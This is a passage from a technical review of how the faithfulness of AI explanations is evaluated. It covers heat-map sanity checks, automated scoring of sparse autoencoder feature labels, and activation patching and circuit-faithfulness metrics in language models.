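Retraining on inputs with parts removed makes the test inputs resemble the training data, but the new network may work differently from the one under investigation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Madsen and colleagues state that their version of the test evaluates a type of network on a task rather than any particular model.

The difference matters most when a network relies on a shortcut. Suppose a network detects COVID-19 from the text markers on X-rays, and a heat map correctly highlights them. After the tester removes the markers, a new network trained on the altered images could learn to use the shoulders or the edges of the picture and be just as accurate. The heat map would then score badly, even though it was right about the original network.

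A heat map can also score well without describing the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps and ran ROAR again. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with a later variant designed to correct some of ROAR's faults.

The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can largely make up for scattered gaps but not for one large hole. Song and colleagues showed this by randomly removing half the pixels from bird photographs and retraining networks on the result. The networks were 71.0 per cent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2 per cent accurate when they formed a single rectangle. The rectangle's position was random, so it revealed nothing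 about the network, but ROAR would rate it an excellent explanation.

This casts some doubt on Hooker and colleagues' ranking. Their random baseline removed scattered pixels, while they noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects. Those methods may have ranked highest partly because of the shape of their heat maps. Across the attribution methods and baselines that Song and colleagues compared, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

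Retraining can also make a method look less faithful than it is. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the tester removes the word from the negative reviews but may leave it in the positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage.

Another approach is to include damaged inputs in the original training, so the tester can examine the same model that people will use. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) used a similar method and then tested nine ways of scoring words without retraining for each test.

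This is probably the best fix for a developer who can plan ahead, but it does not help an auditor who receives a finished model. It also does not resolve the problem in the toy example, where the two scores disagreed even though the model's answers were sensible from the start.

When tests need less computation, researchers can also search directly for the words that score best. Hase and colleagues compared such searches with established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, giving each the same amount of computation. Only one method, a search they designed, consistently beat random search. The explanations it finds are the most faithful only if the score measures faithfulness.

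### Scrambling the model instead of the input

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided damaged inputs by leaving the picture alone and changing the network. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of what it has learned should change when the weights do. They made two checks:

- In the weight check, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after.
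- In the label check, they trained a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. It could only memorise its training examples, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and a method derived from it, Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their heat maps of a bird looked the same after the researchers randomised every weight in the network. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A person who saw the outline of a bird would probably have found the explanation convincing, even though an untrained network would have produced much the same map.

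With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible, partly because the method multiplies its scores by the picture's pixel values. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

Later researchers accepted the principle but questioned how much the results can show. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a heat map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score, because two random patterns barely resemble each other. Gradient heat maps are often noisy, which may be one reason they scored well.

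A faithful heat map should stay partly the same when researchers randomise a network's upper layers. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the lake should score zero before and after the change. Many networks also have connections that carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer with such a connection, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have remained similar too. They recommend using this randomisation check only to establish whether a heat map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

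The result may also depend on the pictures. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check. It highlighted the object that each network needed, and its heat maps differed visibly from those for a random network.

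The evidence on two of the oldest methods is therefore contradictory:

| Test | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising weights and labels (Adebayo and colleagues) | Passes | Fails |
| Randomising with two objects in each picture (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) | Passes | Passes |
| Blurring the highest-scoring regions (Binder and colleagues) | Worse of the two | Better of the two |
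| Removing pixels and retraining (Hooker and colleagues) | No better than random | No better than random |

The failure in the first row is still useful, because an auditor who wants to know what a network has learned should not rely on a heat map that looks the same when the network has learned nothing. A pass shows only that the heat map depends on the weights in some way.

### When the scores disagree

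*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with one another. The method that ranked first on one score was often last on another. The paper advises researchers to report several scores and any disagreements between them.

*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret documents, found a more mixed pattern. Sufficiency and four other scores ranked the explanation methods in much the same order, but infidelity and a score called monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others. The agreement among the first five is limited evidence that they measure correctness, because scores that depend on the model's response to similar damage can all be wrong in the same way.

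Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the scores disagree because they measure different things, although researchers often treat such disagreements as error in measuring a single quantity. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A list of selected words may mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Before choosing a score, a tester has to decide which claim the explanation makes, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues think the explanation's purpose should guide these decisions.

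Their main example is a US lender, which must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons and may not leave one out. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has either a recent default or very high debts, and an applicant has both. A notice that mentions only the default would have a perfect sufficiency score, but if the applicant resolved the default, the model would still reject them because of the debts. Comprehensiveness fits the rule better because it would be zero for that notice and high for one that gave both reasons.

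Other difficulties remain after the claim is decided. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that replaces the applicant's details with those of an approved reference applicant and measures how the score changes. The reasons on the notice can therefore depend on which reference applicant the bank chooses. Some combinations of the two people's details may also be unlike any real applicant, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

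## Do automated scores for descriptions of neurons and features measure correctness?

A heat map explains one output at a time. To find out what a network has learned in general, researchers often describe its parts instead. Gao and colleagues, for example, labelled a neuron in a small model a "quote detector". They could study that neuron by hand, but a large language model has far more neurons than people can study. Many of them also respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them.

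To get units that are easier to describe, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few units from a large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the layer's activity, a long list of numbers. Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity that belongs to one unit, and the matching z is that unit's activation. At any moment, nearly all the activations are zero. The SAE's encoder computes the activations, and its decoder stores the directions. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 units. Because there are so many, researchers rely on language models to write the labels and to grade them.

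### Writing and grading a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic procedure. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2, wrote a short label, and then used the label to predict the neuron's activity. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, reports that the team labelled all 307,200 neurons. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

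Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs. For each unit, their labelling model was given 40 texts of 32 tokens each (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One unit was active in phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the model labelled it as words for movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position". Labels based only on the texts that activated a unit most strongly were precise but missed weaker activations, while some labels based on texts of every activation strength were too vague.

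A label of this kind is a claim that researchers can check, because they can run the network on any text and record exactly when the unit is active. Three scores are common:

| Score | What the scoring model does with the label | Cost for 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the unit's activation at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Decides whether a text activates the unit | $588 |
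| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text are ones that activate the unit | $676 |

The costs are Paulo and colleagues' estimates with Llama 70B as the scoring model. For detection and fuzzing, the score is usually some form of accuracy. For simulation it is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predicted ones p, over all tokens i:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

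where ā and p̄ are the averages. A perfect prediction gives 1, and one unrelated to the unit gives about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes nothing, so the scoring model only has to get the pattern right.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the text is "Don't stop until the bus stop", with each word treated as one token, and the unit has activation 10 on the first "stop" and zero elsewhere. The correct label leads to a perfect prediction, so the correlation r is 1. The broader label "the word 'stop'" leads to a prediction of 10 on both occurrences, and r falls to 0.63. This difference depends on which texts the tester includes. If the text were "Don't stop until the end", both labels would lead to the same prediction and score 1.

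All three scores agree fairly well with human ratings. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels described given texts, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The automated scores, unlike ratings of plausibility, compare the label with the unit's recorded activity, so a strange label can score well if it predicts that activity. However, the scoring model has to understand the label. OpenAI notes that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no words for, and then every short label would score badly.

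### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an example to show how a score can favour the wrong label. A neuron that is active on pictures of pets is tested on six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

- Recall is the share of activating pictures that the label covers.
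- Precision is the share of pictures covered by the label that activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is again the overlap, here the pictures that are both covered and activating, divided by those that are either.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2/3 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 |
| "cat" | 1/3 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 |
| "pet" (correct) | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| "animal" | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

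"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because a label that is too broad still covers everything that activates the neuron. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, because precision doesn't count the activating pictures that a narrow label leaves out. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for all the other labels.

Researchers often evaluate labels by showing people the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. The raters never see, for example, a bear that leaves the neuron inactive, so they have no reason to reject "animal" as too broad.

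### Two checks on the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. They started with units whose correct label was known or closely approximated, and a list of the inputs each label covers. The missing labels test randomly removes half the inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90 per cent of units in every test, on both real units from image and language models and simulated ones.

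Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs). The table gives results on real units for some of the metrics.

| Metric | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
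| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation on top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

Most of the failures occurred with units that are rarely active, which includes nearly all units in an SAE. According to Paulo and colleagues, each unit is active on less than 0.01 per cent of texts. Suppose a unit is active on one text in 10,000, and its label covers that text and one other in 10,000 that leaves the unit inactive. Only half of the texts the label covers activate the unit, so its precision is 0.5. If a tester checks the label against 100 activating texts and 100 random inactive ones, the sample will contain an average of only 0.01 texts that the label wrongly covers, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge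 that researchers need better ways to choose the inactive texts.

The last row of the table covers the method Bills and colleagues used. Correlation passes when the texts are a random sample. But a random sample contains hardly any activating texts, so Bills and colleagues mixed the strongest activating texts with random ones. This saves money and makes the score behave more like recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested the same labels and reports high error rates even for the ones that had seemed most reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues think the mixed sample explains the difference.

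The two checks are meant as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes them may have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

### Would another sample give the same score?

A score must also be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE units several times while changing one part of the procedure: the collection of texts, the random choice of texts within it, the model that writes the labels, or the wording of the label. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect, and regarded anything below 0.5 as poor.

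When only the random choice of texts changed, agreement was poor for every score. In the two language models tested, agreement was −0.02 and −0.05 for simulation, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the ten best units in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict. Rewording the label mattered little for these two scores, with agreement of at least 0.82, but agreement for fuzzing was below 0.3.

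Averages over many units were much steadier. For one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the testing choices they varied, taken together, accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, so a small difference between two published averages may come from the testing procedure. They used a single scoring model and one layer from each language model, and do not claim that the result holds everywhere. They stress that they studied whether scores are consistent, which has to be settled before anyone can ask whether the scores are right.

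A researcher can reduce this problem by repeating the test with several draws and reporting how closely the scores agree. More draws will not help if the scores consistently measure something other than what researchers want to know. Three groups have looked for this fault by comparing ordinary scores with those of a deliberately uninformative substitute.

### Labels for an untrained network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' checks on heat maps to SAEs. If a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, an SAE for a model that has learned nothing should get a low score.

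They used Pythia, a family of transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the activity of five versions of the model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each group of weights kept its original average and spread
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters and leaves the network
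- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They then sampled 100 units from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at every layer they examined, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores and several other common measures of SAE quality showed broadly the same pattern. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in single-layer transformers.

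The labels for the random models may have been correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an SAE can find a unit that is active only on "Tuesday". The label "the word 'Tuesday'" would then be correct and its high score justified. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each unit's activity was spread across tokens. Units in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained model the range widened in later layers, as one would expect if units there represented more abstract ideas.

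A high score can therefore be good evidence that a label fits its unit without being evidence that the unit reflects anything the model learned. Someone who wants to understand the model's reasoning needs both kinds of evidence. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one labelling model, and they do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend that researchers routinely include a random model for comparison and develop measures of how abstract a unit is.

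### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They tried three versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, every unit's direction stayed at its random starting value, and the SAE learned only when to activate each unit.
- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate a unit stayed random. The SAE could learn only the directions and how strong a response has to be to count.
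- In the soft-frozen version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 would mean no change.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same data, mostly using one layer of the model Gemma 2 2B, and compared them on four standard tests. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 units and used each label to sort 50 activating texts from 50 others, which is a form of detection. Probing measured how well a single unit's activation predicted a property of a text, such as its sentiment. For causal editing, they replaced some of the activations for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. A successful edit would change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer about the language spoken there as French.

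| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of the layer's variation that the SAE reproduces) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Only the soft-frozen version matched these headline figures throughout. With a fully frozen decoder or encoder, reconstruction fell to about 0.6, and editing scores were roughly 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. Probing scores held up better. In one comparison, the frozen decoder equalled the ordinary SAE at 0.70, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance.

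The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction at the limit of 0.8 has 64 per cent of its squared length along the random starting direction (0.8² = 0.64), which leaves 36 per cent for learning. Its encoder was free to learn as usual, and the interpretability score depends only on which texts activate a unit, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is a stricter test of that score, and only about 30 per cent of its units scored above 0.7. The result is strong evidence that these tests are a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the right directions, but weaker evidence that labels score well when the activations themselves are random.

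Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In a separate experiment on synthetic data, they found that an SAE could reconstruct the data well without recovering the true features. They want designers of new SAEs to show that their methods clearly beat the versions with random parts.

### Scoring a label without reading it

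In both of these experiments, a language model still used the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how high a score is possible without the label. The main data were 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random units from a GPT-2 SAE, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels and scores for SAE units. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the unit and five that do not. Each text has some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

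The program that prepares these tests marks tokens differently in activating texts and false examples. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest in that text. The false examples have no activations, so it marks a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens in each. That number is the average count of active tokens in the activating texts, including weakly active ones, rounded up. The false examples therefore tend to have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

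Chen's rule accepts an example unless it has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to false ones. In one run, every genuine example had one mark and every false example had two, so the rule classified all 25 correctly. The measure of success was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of genuine examples accepted and the share of false examples rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Counting rule | Language-model scorers |
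|---|---|---|
| 500 GPT-2 units, rule knows the number of marks on false examples | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Same units, rule has to infer the number | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| 500 new GPT-2 units, rule has to infer the number | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| 27 runs for the model Gemma, rule has to infer the number | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The rule in the first row had an advantage because it used a number that the program had calculated from the activations. A version of Chen's rule without that number treated the largest count in the run as a sign of a false example. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, then tested it unchanged on new units, where it still beat the language models. The difference for Gemma was too uncertain to interpret. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The software that the site appears to use gave the same marks as the reconstruction for every item, though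 the exact version the site uses is unknown.

Other scores have similar weaknesses. Many of Neuronpedia's stored texts are 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the highest activation. In the activating texts for the GPT-2 units, that was the ninth token 91.3 per cent of the time. Predicting activity only at the centre gave a simulation score of 0.732. For 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had labelled, the files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest scored 0.227, while GPT-4 with the labels had scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not know the order of the texts, so it could not have used it.

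### Did the language models use the shortcut?

The scoring models may not have counted marks, even though counting them would have been enough to pass the test. When Chen compared genuine examples within the same run, two language models were no less likely to accept those with the same number of marks as the false examples than to accept the others. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did accept genuine examples 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked, but those examples may also have been harder to judge.

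Chen also rebuilt the tests so that false examples had the same pattern of marks as genuine ones. The counting rule fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 on the original tests and only 0.001 lower on the new ones, so its accuracy evidently did not come from the marks.

There is also direct evidence that labels contain real information. Chen cut new texts at random positions, so that the location of the activation provided no clues, and ran a simulation test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the correct labels, and 0.013 when it was given labels from other units. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019.

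Chen does not conclude that published rankings of units or SAEs are wrong. Jev's scores ranked 49 units in much the same order on the stored texts as on the new texts (rank correlation 0.732), and removing the shortcut left the difference between two SAEs almost unchanged. But Chen made only a few comparisons, and the test for damage to rankings may not be sensitive. Planting a positional clue in the texts of some units raised their scores but hardly changed their order, so the experiment did not establish whether the test would detect a real reordering.

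### Reporting the best rule that ignores the label

Chen's proposed remedy is to report each score next to the best score that any of a chosen set of simple rules achieves on the same items without using the label. The score counts as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > best rule without a label ≥ score with a label from another unit

The left-hand comparison checks that exploiting how the test was built would not produce as good a score. The right-hand comparison checks that the score depends on this particular label, not just on the scoring model's general skill at such tests. The counting rule reached 0.969, so by this standard the stored average of 0.838 is not evidence about the labels. On the rebuilt tests, Llama scored about 0.86 and the rule scored 0.499, which meets the left-hand condition.

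Chen also recommends removing the known clues by cutting texts at random positions and giving false examples the same pattern of marks as genuine ones. In simulation scoring, researchers should separately report how well the label predicts which tokens are active within a text, since a model can get part of the overall score by only distinguishing active texts from inactive ones.

This improvement takes little effort, but it protects only against shortcuts that someone has included in the rules. It also doesn't solve the earlier problems. The label "the word 'stop'" could still pass if the sample contained no misleading uses of "stop", and a correct label for a unit in a random network would rightly pass. A convincing evaluation would also need a fair sample of inactive texts and a random model for comparison.

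### When a unit is active and what it does

Even a label that predicts a unit's activity perfectly may not show what the model uses the unit for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in either case, so simulation, detection and fuzzing could not distinguish between the two uses.

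*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a label as two claims. The first is that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The second is that the neuron causally affects how the model handles the concept, which researchers can test by changing the neuron's activity. Even for the labels with the highest GPT-4 confidence, the neurons had little or no causal effect.

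A unit can also score poorly when it has a simple description, if that description is of its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a unit in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. No simple description of the input texts fits it, and its detection score is only 0.6. They developed another score for such cases. They increase a unit's activity while the model writes, then measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier for a second model to predict. On average, units with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than units with high ones, so some units that look unexplained may have a simple description of this kind.

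## Do experiments on a model's internals settle the question?

To find out what a model uses a unit for, researchers change the unit's activity while the model is running and watch the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this kind of intervention as the usual way to verify claims about a model's internals, and value it because the test does not rely on the explanation. Researchers use the explanation to predict a change in the output, then check whether it occurs. As in the tests that remove parts of the input, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation reasonable.

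The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activity on that prompt, then substitutes it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

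### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

The researchers traced the answer through their readable stand-in for the model, which has 30 million units, and grouped units with related meanings. The "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, which combined with a "say a capital" group to produce "Austin". Because they had traced the stand-in, this was only a hypothesis about the model itself. They tested it by changing the activity of these groups in the original model:

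- Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that were not capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" group with a "California" group changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers had found the California units by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

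The last result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

The stand-in also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the experiment does not show that the model always goes through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The explanation "The model works out the state first" is therefore faithful to only part of the computation.

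Some of the internal effects are also weaker evidence than they seem. The procedure holds activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will match the traced diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Šekrst and Geld agree that these changes keep the test partly independent of the stand-in, but point out that the manipulated units still belong to the stand-in. They also object that the method takes too much human work to be used widely. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand the diagram for a single prompt, before any follow-up experiments.

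Many interventions have less clear results. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that changing one unit often affects several behaviours, and that the same change may work on one input but fail on a similar one. They cite the case of researchers who used chat conversations to identify a unit for refusing requests, which did not generalise to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to include predicted effects and clear criteria for failure, and to hold on inputs unlike those the claims were based on.

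### Removing everything except the circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually disable the rest of the model and check whether it can still do the task. The best-known example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in the small version of GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and Wang and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the circuit preserves:

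score = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) ÷ (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", full model) × 100%

A score of 100 per cent means that the circuit's output favours "Mary" over "John" as strongly as the full model's does, and a negative score means that it favours "John". The circuit scored 87 per cent.

Disabling a component means replacing its output with something else, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score depends heavily on how researchers do this. They varied three choices:

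- **The replacement.** Wang and colleagues used a component's average activity over similar sentences containing three different names. Using its activity on just one such sentence gave lower scores.
- **The parts removed.** Removing individual connections between components gave much higher scores than removing whole components.
- **The positions.** Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies the word positions at which each component matters. Ignoring this and removing the other components at every position, with no exceptions for particular words, gave lower scores.

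Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as particular connections at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit in that form, the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did.

Even the order in which researchers average and calculate percentages changes the score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by averaging the percentages.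 Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Setting a component's activity to zero deletes everything it carries, including information common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing the activity with its average over similar sentences deletes only what varies between them, such as which name is repeated. Zeros therefore suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to write a name, while averages suit one who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names. They found that the correct circuit depended on the replacement even in a tiny network built from a known program.

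A score of 87 per cent can therefore be a sound answer to a narrow question, as long as the researchers state the question. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They recommend describing the procedure precisely and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer's activity. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model does not normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, the units have activity h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is

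y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The unit h₁ also contains the number but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but its activity is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activity from the input 5.

| What the researcher does | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the input 1 unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
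| Runs the input 5 unchanged | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs the input 1, patches h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs the input 1, patches the direction "h₁ and h₂ equally" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch has to raise the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each. Changing h₁ has no effect, but h₂, which is normally 0, becomes 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching this direction works as well as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

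Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 on the task with two names. They looked for the direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They ran the search both in a layer of neurons that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task and in the residual stream, the shared activity that every layer reads from and adds to.

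| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. If the model used the direction, deleting that part should have made little difference. The direction in the residual stream passed a comparable check, with a fall of 127.5 per cent, which means that the model came to prefer the wrong name. This direction also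 lay where the earlier circuit analysis predicted. Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful account of how the model stores the position.

Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to a model's weights can make it state a new fact by opening the same kind of pathway. A successful edit therefore does not show that the old fact was stored in the changed weights.

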